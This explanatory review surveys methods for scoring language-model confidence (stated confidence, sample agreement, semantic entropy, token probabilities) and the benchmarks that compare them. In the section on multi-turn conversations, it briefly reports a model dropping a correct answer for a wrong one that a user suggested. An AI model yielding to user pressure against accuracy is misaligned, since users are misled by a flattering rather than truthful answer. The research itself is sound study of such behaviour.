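The paper also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a missing-word task. A predictor like this might learn only how hard questions are in general, so the paper compared two models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.409 on the questions only A got right and 0.477 on those only B got right. P(IK) therefore contained a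 little information about the particular model.

### Stated confidence

In the numeric form of stated confidence, the model writes a number next to its answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, used the prompt "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", and asked for a number from 0 to 100. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white ones, the model wrote "3, 85%".

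In the verbal form, the model states its confidence in words. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose one of five labels, from "very sure" to "very unsure". The order of the labels is enough to compute an AUROC, but measuring calibration requires assigning a probability to each label.

The top-k form asks the model for its *k* best guesses and the probability that each is correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 5%. Xiong and colleagues credit this form to a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues. Listing alternatives is meant to make the model less confident in its first guess.

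In all three forms, the confidence is generated text. The model picks the tokens of "85%" from next-token distributions, just as it picks the tokens of the answer, and on another run it might write "90%". The procedure does not tie the number to the probability of the answer or to how often the model is right. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggest that models imitate how people express confidence in the training text.

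With so few distinct values, many answers get the same score. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Averaged over eight datasets, the confidence scores from a plain numeric prompt had an AUROC ranging from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4, and a calibration error ranging from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning reduced the calibration error, but often not because the model judged its own answers better. On school mathematics, such a prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80.3%, closer to its high stated confidence. The calibration error therefore fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but the AUROC got worse, falling from 0.65 to 0.55. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "confident" or "cautious"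 made little difference.

### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to sample several answers and use the fraction that match the answer under test as its confidence score. If four of five samples match, the score is 0.8.

This share also estimates the probability of an answer across all possible reasoning traces, a value that no program can calculate exactly. If seven of ten sampled traces end in "64", the estimated probability of "64" at that sampling temperature is 0.7.

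Xiong and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's confidence in two ways, by the agreement among five sampled answers and by a single confidence that the model stated, using step-by-step prompts for both. The average AUROC over five datasets was 0.730 for agreement and 0.564 for stated confidence. The gap was largest on school mathematics (0.927 against 0.548) and close to zero on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference (0.608 against 0.598).

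A single top-k prompt reached 0.652, but this result is hard to compare with the others. GPT-3.5 got only 22.8% of the school mathematics problems right with that prompt, so the scores applied to a different set of answers.

Xiong and colleagues also combine the two signals by weighting each sample by its stated confidence, which raised the average AUROC to 0.745. For example, if three samples agree with the answer at 90% confidence each and two disagree at 60% each, the score is 270/390, or 0.69, instead of the unweighted 0.6.

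Bao and colleagues vary the question instead of relying on random sampling. They give the model seven versions of each problem with the same meaning, such as a Chinese translation or a different layout, and calculate the share of answer pairs that match. In one case, the model answered "A" to three versions and "E" to two, and gave no usable answer to the other two. The three As form three matching pairs and the two Es form one, so 4 of the 21 pairs match, a score of 0.19. The model had answered the original version correctly, so a low score does not always mean that an answer is wrong.

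### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice options, but two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised the formula and tested it on newer models. The method has four steps:

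1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution over meanings.

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Here *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning. The simplest version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group as *P*(*c* | *x*). Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about the capital of Australia:

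| Meaning | Samples | Share | −share × log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 0.80. Without grouping, ten different strings would give an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be 0.

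To group the answers, a second model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The model compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand for each of two datasets and found about 93% and 95% correct. At a high sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

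Grouping also depends on how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

### How to weight the samples

When token probabilities are available, a program can use them to weight the samples. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, the exponential of the average log probability per token. Suppose these are 0.8 for each Canberra answer, 0.5 for each Sydney answer and 0.4 for the Melbourne answer. The group totals are then 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.62.

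Kuhn and colleagues' original estimator instead averages −log *P*(*c* | *x*) over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For the shares in the table, this gives 1.42. If one Sydney answer changed to Canberra, making the groups eight, one and one, the samples would agree more and the entropy would fall to 0.64. The equal-weight average would rise to 1.61, because small groups have large values of −log *P* and count as much as big ones. Kuhn and colleagues also weight groups equally but use raw sequence probabilities that do not add up to 1, so their values differ from these. Farquhar and colleagues' version weights each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires.

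Another objection, raised in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), is that semantic entropy lacked a proper theoretical grounding. The paper derives it from the standard theory for classifiers. In that derivation, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the possible outcomes, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two, but they attribute the errors that semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge.

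The distinction matters for questions with many good answers. "Name a celebrated civil rights leader" can produce high semantic entropy even if every answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found a related problem with the ordinary entropy of sampled answers. On programming tasks, it predicted correctness less well as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

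SentenceSAR replaces the groups with degrees of similarity, so it does not have to decide whether two answers mean exactly the same thing. For *M* sampled answers, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\Bigl(p(y_i \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j)\,p(y_j \mid x)\Bigr)$$

where *s* is the similarity between two answers and *t* is a constant that sets how much the other answers count. An answer gets credit for its own probability and for the probabilities of answers that resemble it. The score is low when the samples are probable and similar to one another.

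### Agreement and confidence in one output

Agreement among samples differs from confidence in a single output. A model can write one answer with high token probabilities throughout and still give a different answer on the next run, or it can give the same answer ten times in wordings that each have low probability. Discrete semantic entropy measures only agreement, while the probability-weighted version combines agreement with the model's confidence in each sample.

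The combination has limits. If all ten answers fall into one group, that group's share is 1, so Farquhar and colleagues' score is 0 however low the token probabilities are. When there are several groups, weighting favours probable wordings, which already tend to be sampled more often.

Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than any particular answer. Farquhar and colleagues compute it from ten samples at temperature 1, then use it to predict whether a separate answer, generated at temperature 0.1, is correct. The answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" to the same question would get the same score, whereas P(True), stated confidence and the share of matching samples can all give them different scores.

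None of the sampling methods can detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present their score as a detector of confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude consistent errors learned from false training data.

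### Early results for semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available language models, using about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. On the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Length-normalised entropy without grouping reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping added only 0.03 and 0.02. Using the number of groups as the score gave 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

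Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic word problems. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

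Grouping may have helped more in the later tests because the answers were full sentences, which can vary more in wording than the short answers in the earlier tests. The two papers also graded answers differently. Kuhn and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference answer, while Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference.

P(True) also did much worse than semantic entropy in the 2023 tests, but those tests used smaller models and fewer examples in the prompt than Kadavath and colleagues used. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size and thought it might become more competitive. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods rank on current models.

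The 2024 paper also extended the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which the researchers split into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was its average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score ranked the claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

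### What each method costs

The table counts model calls for one question, including the call that writes the answer.

| Score | Model calls | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the same reply | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence in a separate chat | 2 | None |
| P(True) | 2 | None |
| P(True) with five samples shown | 6 | None |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | Matching the answers |
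| Agreement across seven rewordings | 8 | Writing the rewordings |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11 | Up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions |
| SentenceSAR with ten samples | 11 | 45 similarity scores |

Grouping usually takes fewer comparisons than the worst case. In the Canberra example, if the seven matching answers come first, the program needs 11 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues used a comparison model with 1.5 billion parameters, which took little compute compared with generating the answers. They found that using more than ten samples brought no significant improvement.

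P(True) takes more queries when a service hides token probabilities. For GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues sent the true-or-false prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. Their method for biographies needs even more sampling, with 18 new answers for every factual claim.

The number of calls can also understate the difference in computation between methods. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per question, ten more samples add about 100,000 tokens, while the second call for P(True) needs the probabilities for only one token. Braun and colleagues note that repeated sampling becomes a greater burden as models spend more computation on each answer. They cite a 2024 paper in which Kossen and colleagues trained probes, small predictors that use a model's internal activity to approximate semantic entropy. A probe avoids repeated sampling when the system is in use, but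 it must first be trained and needs access to the model's internal activity.

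## How well do the scores predict errors in recent comparisons?

No score has performed best in every large comparison since 2025. The ranking depends on the task, the model and the measure of success. These comparisons pool outputs of different lengths and questions of different difficulty, so differences in length or difficulty may explain part of a score's good result.

### Short answers, long outputs and single claims

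Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues compared nearly 30 uncertainty scores in a benchmark they built on LM-Polygraph, a software library that runs many scores on the same outputs. Their main tests used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, two base models (pretrained but not trained to follow instructions). The tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a passage (CoQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics, translation and news summaries. Mathematics and multiple-choice answers were graded as right or wrong. For the other tasks, the main grader was a model that rated how well the output matched a reference. The results are prediction-rejection ratios, where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect.

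Few scores did better than sequence probability, the simplest one. On MMLU it ranked first for Stable LM and second for Mistral. Scores that compare sampled answers usually did well on TriviaQA and CoQA but much worse on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter and samples can't differ much. P(True) was mostly no better than chance, possibly because the models were too small to judge their own answers.

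The order changed with the length of the output, measured here in characters:

| Score | 1–2 | 25–85 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Similarity among samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The fourth score uses a second model to judge whether each sampled answer implies the others, then averages the results. Its ability to predict errors declined least in long outputs, while the token-based scores lost most of theirs. However, the table does not isolate the effect of length, because the columns also differ in task. The shortest outputs include the multiple-choice letters, and the longest include worked solutions to mathematics problems.

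The team also tested instruction-tuned versions of the two models and GPT-4o-mini, computing the scores from only the text the models generated. Scores that compare sampled answers predicted errors clearly better than the models' stated confidence on TriviaQA and CoQA, but stated confidence did better on MMLU.

One comparison tested how well scores identify the wrong claims in a long text. Models wrote biographies of 100 people in English, Arabic, Russian or Chinese. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and labelled each one as supported or not, and its labels matched human labels 89% to 98% of the time. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was the best score in nearly every test. At each position, CCP uses a second model to check whether the other likely tokens would change the meaning, and counts them as uncertainty only if they would. In "born in 1903", for example, a high probability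 for "1904" counts as uncertainty because "1904" would contradict the claim.

CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.61 for Chinese to 0.74 for English text from Mistral. The product of the claim's token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.65. Even at 0.74, the best result, a randomly chosen false claim would be ranked as safer than a randomly chosen true one about a quarter of the time.

GPT-4's mistakes add noise to these results. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this problem with SALT, a benchmark of questions that each have exactly one correct long answer. A program generates the questions and works out the answers. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products of matrices, predicting the output of code, logical deduction, translating DNA letters into their complements,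 and listing all words of one category in a passage. The team tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

SALT grades each answer in small units, called atoms, and in lines. In a matrix, an atom is one number and a line is one row. For most models, the scores were much better at separating correct lines from incorrect ones than at separating correct atoms from incorrect ones. Among atoms within the same output, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A score may therefore help locate a row that contains an error without identifying which number is wrong.

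The sum of log probabilities over a unit was best at ranking units by correctness, and scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both ranking and calibration. This sum is the logarithm of the unit's sequence probability, so the result is consistent with sequence probability's strong performance in LM-Polygraph. Both scores depend on length, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from length.

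The low results for atoms may partly reflect SALT's grading rule, which matches units by position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter moves one place, and the program marks many of them wrong even if the model translated each one correctly. A token-based score is unlikely to flag those letters. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the sequences before grading, which affected some tasks, but they kept the strict rule, which they considered more realistic.

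Real errors also tend to follow earlier errors. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an output were wrong, the next atom was correct only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, the researchers changed letters in the models' own DNA translations and had the models continue from there. Introducing errors made later letters less accurate, and fixing errors made them more accurate, but by a smaller amount. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, but most of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

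### What instruction tuning does to token probabilities

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on examples of following instructions and often on human preferences. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Up to 20 models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the probability of that letter was the confidence score. The questions covered general knowledge, science, school mathematics and graduate-level science.

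Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families. Many tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one letter on almost every question, including those they got wrong. The paper calls this polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

Suppose a polarized model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives each answer a probability of about 0.99. Its calibration error is about 0.29, and a filter that accepts answers scoring above 0.9 accepts every error. If the same model gets 99% right on an easier test, its calibration error falls almost to zero, although its confidence is no more informative about individual answers. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the full distribution of scores alongside the calibration error.

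They also argue that recalibration cannot repair polarized scores because the information is gone. This would be true if every answer had exactly the same score, but scores can be squeezed together without changing order. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options, and gives its chosen answers probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999. Both look certain, but the second still ranks higher when AUROC is computed. Recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 5 gives 0.80 and 0.86, which a filter could use.

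The dispute is therefore about whether small differences near 1 still track correctness. Müller and colleagues say these differences are mostly noise when one option is much more probable than the others, but they did not test other temperatures, and they focused mainly on calibration rather than AUROC. The SALT results suggest that the differences do track correctness, at least for whole lines, since token probabilities gave the best rankings there and the models included instruction-tuned ones. Polarization clearly makes raw probabilities poor estimates of accuracy, but how much it harms ranking has to be measured for each model and task.

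Reasoning models differed by family. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probability again collapsed onto one letter. In the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models it stayed more spread out, and these models were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Their traces were much longer and covered several options, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an answer early. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but they could not vary those methods, which are not public.

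SALT directly compares ranking with and without reasoning. Amit and colleagues paired models of the same size and architecture, one trained to reason and one not, and also tested ordinary models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but it lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58. Accuracy rose more and AUROC fell more in models trained to reason than in models that were only prompted to. In a further analysis, higher accuracy accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant additional effect on it.

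The AUROC is probably lower partly because SALT scores only the tokens of the final answer. By then the trace may already contain the answer, which the model can easily copy whether it is right or wrong. The errors that remain after reasoning may also be harder to detect than the ones it removes. The trace itself may still contain a useful signal.

### Confidence after long reasoning and web searches

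Müller and colleagues' second experiment covered whole responses instead of single letters. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote ten responses to each prompt, using questions from eight datasets, for a total of 685,000 responses. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. The questions had known answers, and a language model extracted the conclusion from each response. When the team used three different models to check 10,000 responses, all three agreed on 97.7%.

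The paper compares four scores on these responses. Agreement among the ten final answers was well calibrated across models and datasets, even for long solutions. Stated confidence was nearly always high and, in instruction-tuned models, had no visible relationship with accuracy. It did somewhat better in the gpt-oss models on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models, which the paper attributes to polarization, since P(True) is itself a token probability. CCP was close to 0 for nearly all responses.

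CCP fails largely because of how the paper applies it. The paper multiplies the token scores to get a response's score, so the score shrinks with length, just as sequence probability does. The paper leaves out perplexity and mean token entropy because they do not produce numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore shows that one product of token scores fails on long responses, but does not show that token probabilities are useless there.

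The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate how well the winning score predicts errors. The models judged each of the four options in a separate prompt, so three out of four judgements were about a wrong option. A model that rejects an obviously wrong option ten times out of ten counts as both consistent and correct.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reported better results for stated confidence in commercial models. The study asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence as a probability between 0 and 1. Their average stated confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but confidence varied less than accuracy across tests. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right,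 and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A filter with a fixed threshold would therefore accept too many errors on the hard questions and reject too many correct answers on the easy ones.

The researchers had the models predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The models also gave the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers compared this with the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. Across all ranges, the average calibration error was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

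The best results for stated confidence come from agents, systems that use tools over many steps to complete a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Each agent could search the web and read pages, making up to 80 tool calls. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for answers that are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. Every model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. A language model checked the final answers against the correct ones.

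Confidence stated at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC for this score and for the token-based scores.

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, final step | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity, final step | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Entropy, highest step | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Maximum token entropy, highest step | 0.61 | 0.76 |

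For two of the models, the researchers also computed scores by comparing the answers from all eight attempts. Stated confidence predicted errors better than every one of these scores on both sets of web questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, discrete semantic entropy did better than stated confidence, with 0.78 against 0.76 for one model and 0.82 against 0.74 for the other, but it required eight attempts instead of one.

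Stated confidence predicted errors poorly earlier in the task. No score had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the task, and none reached 0.70 when it was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway mean AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five scores did not beat stated confidence at any point.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. An agent may be confident about a line of search that it later drops, or doubtful just before it finds the right page. A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one change of direction in 86.8% of BrowseComp attempts. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change, and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern appeared within groups of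 questions of similar difficulty.

That evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it, since steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has read more. By the final step, it may have found a page that confirms its answer or failed to find one. A model answering from memory has no pages to check, so an AUROC of 0.85 here is weak evidence about stated confidence on closed-book questions. The practical lesson for agents is to check confidence at the end and start again if it is low, which worked better in the paper's experiments than stepping in partway through.

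### When good calibration hides poor separation

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three confidence signals: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe that reads the model's internal activity before it answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems, and fixed their hypotheses and main tests in advance. Automatic graders marked the answers and matched human judgement on 195 of 200 checked outputs.

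The calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The results contradicted the team's prediction that agreement would be clearly better calibrated than stated confidence.

To see what the calibration error leaves out, they split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

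Here *b* is a bin of answers with similar confidence, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in it, *n* is the total number of answers, and *ȳ* is the overall share of correct answers. Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. The last term depends only on *ȳ*.

Suppose 28% of the answers are correct. A score that gives every answer 0.28 has perfect reliability but a resolution of 0. A score that sorts the answers into two equal bins, one 6% correct and the other 50%, has a resolution of 0.048.

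The first comparison used a different mix of questions for each signal. On the 842 questions with all three signals, where 28% of the answers were correct, the results were:

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error but the best Brier score, and twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten groups of questions, it never went above 0.5 after recalibration. A developer who chose between these signals by calibration error alone would pick the one that is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models are small and several generations old, so the exact ratio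 between the resolutions may not hold for current ones, but with any model, a score can have low calibration error and still separate right from wrong answers poorly.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation without a language model to show that calibration error and AUROC can give different results. One score is randomly set to 1 or 0, and its probability of being 1 equals the chance of a correct answer to the question. Its calibration error is poor, at 0.33, but its AUROC is above chance, at 0.67. A second score equals the chance of a correct answer to the question and ignores the answer given. Its calibration error is only 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, so good results on both measures do not show that a score can judge an individual answer.

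Xia and colleagues tested five methods on nine language models. Several methods that did well on calibration or ranking gave different scores when only the prompt's wording changed, or gave similar scores to answers with different meanings.

Recalibration can make ranking worse. In SALT, the method with the lowest calibration error sorted outputs into bins and replaced each score with the accuracy of its bin. This lowered AUROC because outputs in the same bin became tied. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues recommend fitting a rising curve instead.

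### Scores that move apart

Scores that measure the same underlying confidence should rise and fall together. Ghosh and colleagues tested this for stated confidence alone by asking for it in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The correlations between the three formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, far below the team's minimum of 0.60. The model stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but it passed on 26.8% of those questions when given the choice.

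*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) follows several scores through a conversation. A model answers a short factual question, and the user then asks again, agrees, suggests a wrong answer or supplies the correct one. The clearest results are for Qwen2.5-7B:

- Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or rose.
- The length-normalised probability of the answer often rose on the same turns.
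- P(True) barely moved when the user asked again or agreed. When the user suggested a wrong answer it fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 where the model dropped a correct answer for a wrong one.
- A probe trained on the first answers rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one.

After one message from the user, calibration error fell for stated confidence, rose for answer probability and stayed about the same for P(True).

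Tran concludes that the scores cannot all be estimates of a single confidence. Part of the explanation may be that an answer already in the conversation is easier to repeat, so its token probabilities can rise without new evidence that it is correct. The fall in stated confidence was mostly specific to Qwen2.5-7B, and Tran measured P(True) only for that model on trivia questions, so the exact pattern may not hold for other models. A threshold set on first answers may still be wrong for later ones.

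Higher confidence after a repeated question also doesn't show that the model has checked its answer. Of 81 trivia answers that were still wrong after the user repeated the question, further repetition corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model could abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

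### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

| Score | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Short outputs (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues); whole lines (Amit and colleagues) | Long outputs (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues); calibration after instruction tuning (Müller and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Agents at the final step (Li, Yu and colleagues); multiple choice (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) | Exact long answers (Amit and colleagues); long science answers (Müller and colleagues); small models (Ghosh and colleagues) |
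| Agreement among samples | Free-text answers (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues); long science answers (Müller and colleagues); small models (Ghosh and colleagues) | Multiple choice (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) |
| P(True) | Trivia in conversation (Tran) | Small base models (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues); long science answers (Müller and colleagues) |

Agreement among samples has predicted errors most consistently across studies. It did well with base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and on both calibration and ranking, though no single study tested all of these. The main exception is when an answer can take only a few values, where sequence probability from a single output does as well or better. Agreement also needs a reliable way to decide which answers match. SALT, which compared the most models, focused on token probabilities and stated confidence, so its ranking does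 not show whether agreement would have come first.

The results conflict most on stated confidence, which predicted errors better than token probabilities for agents but worse in SALT. Model size does not explain the difference, because both studies included large recent models. The tasks may explain it, since an agent can judge its answer against the pages it has read, while a model multiplying matrices has to state its confidence in many separate numbers. Testing this explanation would require the same models to answer the same questions with and without access to evidence.

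Müller and colleagues found token probabilities poorly calibrated, while Amit and colleagues found them useful for ranking. These findings are compatible because the same score can have both properties. Similarly, one study can find better calibration for reasoning models while another finds worse ranking.

The studies also graded outputs in different ways, such as exact matching in SALT and language models in the agent study. The grading method can change which score predicts errors best, even when the outputs stay the same. In LM-Polygraph's translation tests, scores based on similarity among samples were clearly best under one quality measure, but no score was best overall under the other.

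## Can the way answers are graded make a score look better than it is?

Grading mistakes that are unrelated to an uncertainty score usually make a good score look weaker than it is. But if the grader and the score are both influenced by the same feature of an answer, such as its length, even a useless score can appear to predict errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument with a proof and an experiment.

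### Word-overlap, embedding and model-judge graders

Word-overlap graders count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, originally a measure of summary quality, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *m* words, the answer *a* words and the reference *r* words, the usual version of the measure is

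$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a + r}$$

The grader marks an answer correct if this value exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model wrote a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". Its F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15, so the grader marks it wrong. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer passes only if it has five words or fewer. A wrong answer can also pass. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model writes "23 episodes", the F1 is 0.5.

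The recall variant of ROUGE-L divides *m* by the length of the reference alone, so extra words in the answer do not lower the score. A model could therefore raise its score by listing several guesses.

Embedding graders convert both texts into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. BERTScore does this token by token, and SentenceBERT compares whole texts. These graders need a threshold too.

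Model judges are language models that decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. Some are general models that receive the question, the reference and the answer in a prompt. Others, such as AlignScore, are smaller models trained to rate whether two texts are consistent. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviews 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 26 used model judges, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 11 used embedding similarity, with some papers using more than one method.

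### Random errors and shared errors

Let *A* be the true AUROC, *a* the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. The measured AUROC compares answers marked correct with answers marked incorrect. If the grader's errors are independent of the score, each pair falls into one of three cases:

- Both labels are right, with probability *ab*. The score then ranks the pair in the expected order with probability *A*.
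- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The expected order is now the reverse of the true one, so the probability is 1 − *A*.
- One label is wrong. Both answers are really correct or both are really incorrect, so the score ranks them in the expected order half the time.

Santilli and colleagues add up these cases, and the sum simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

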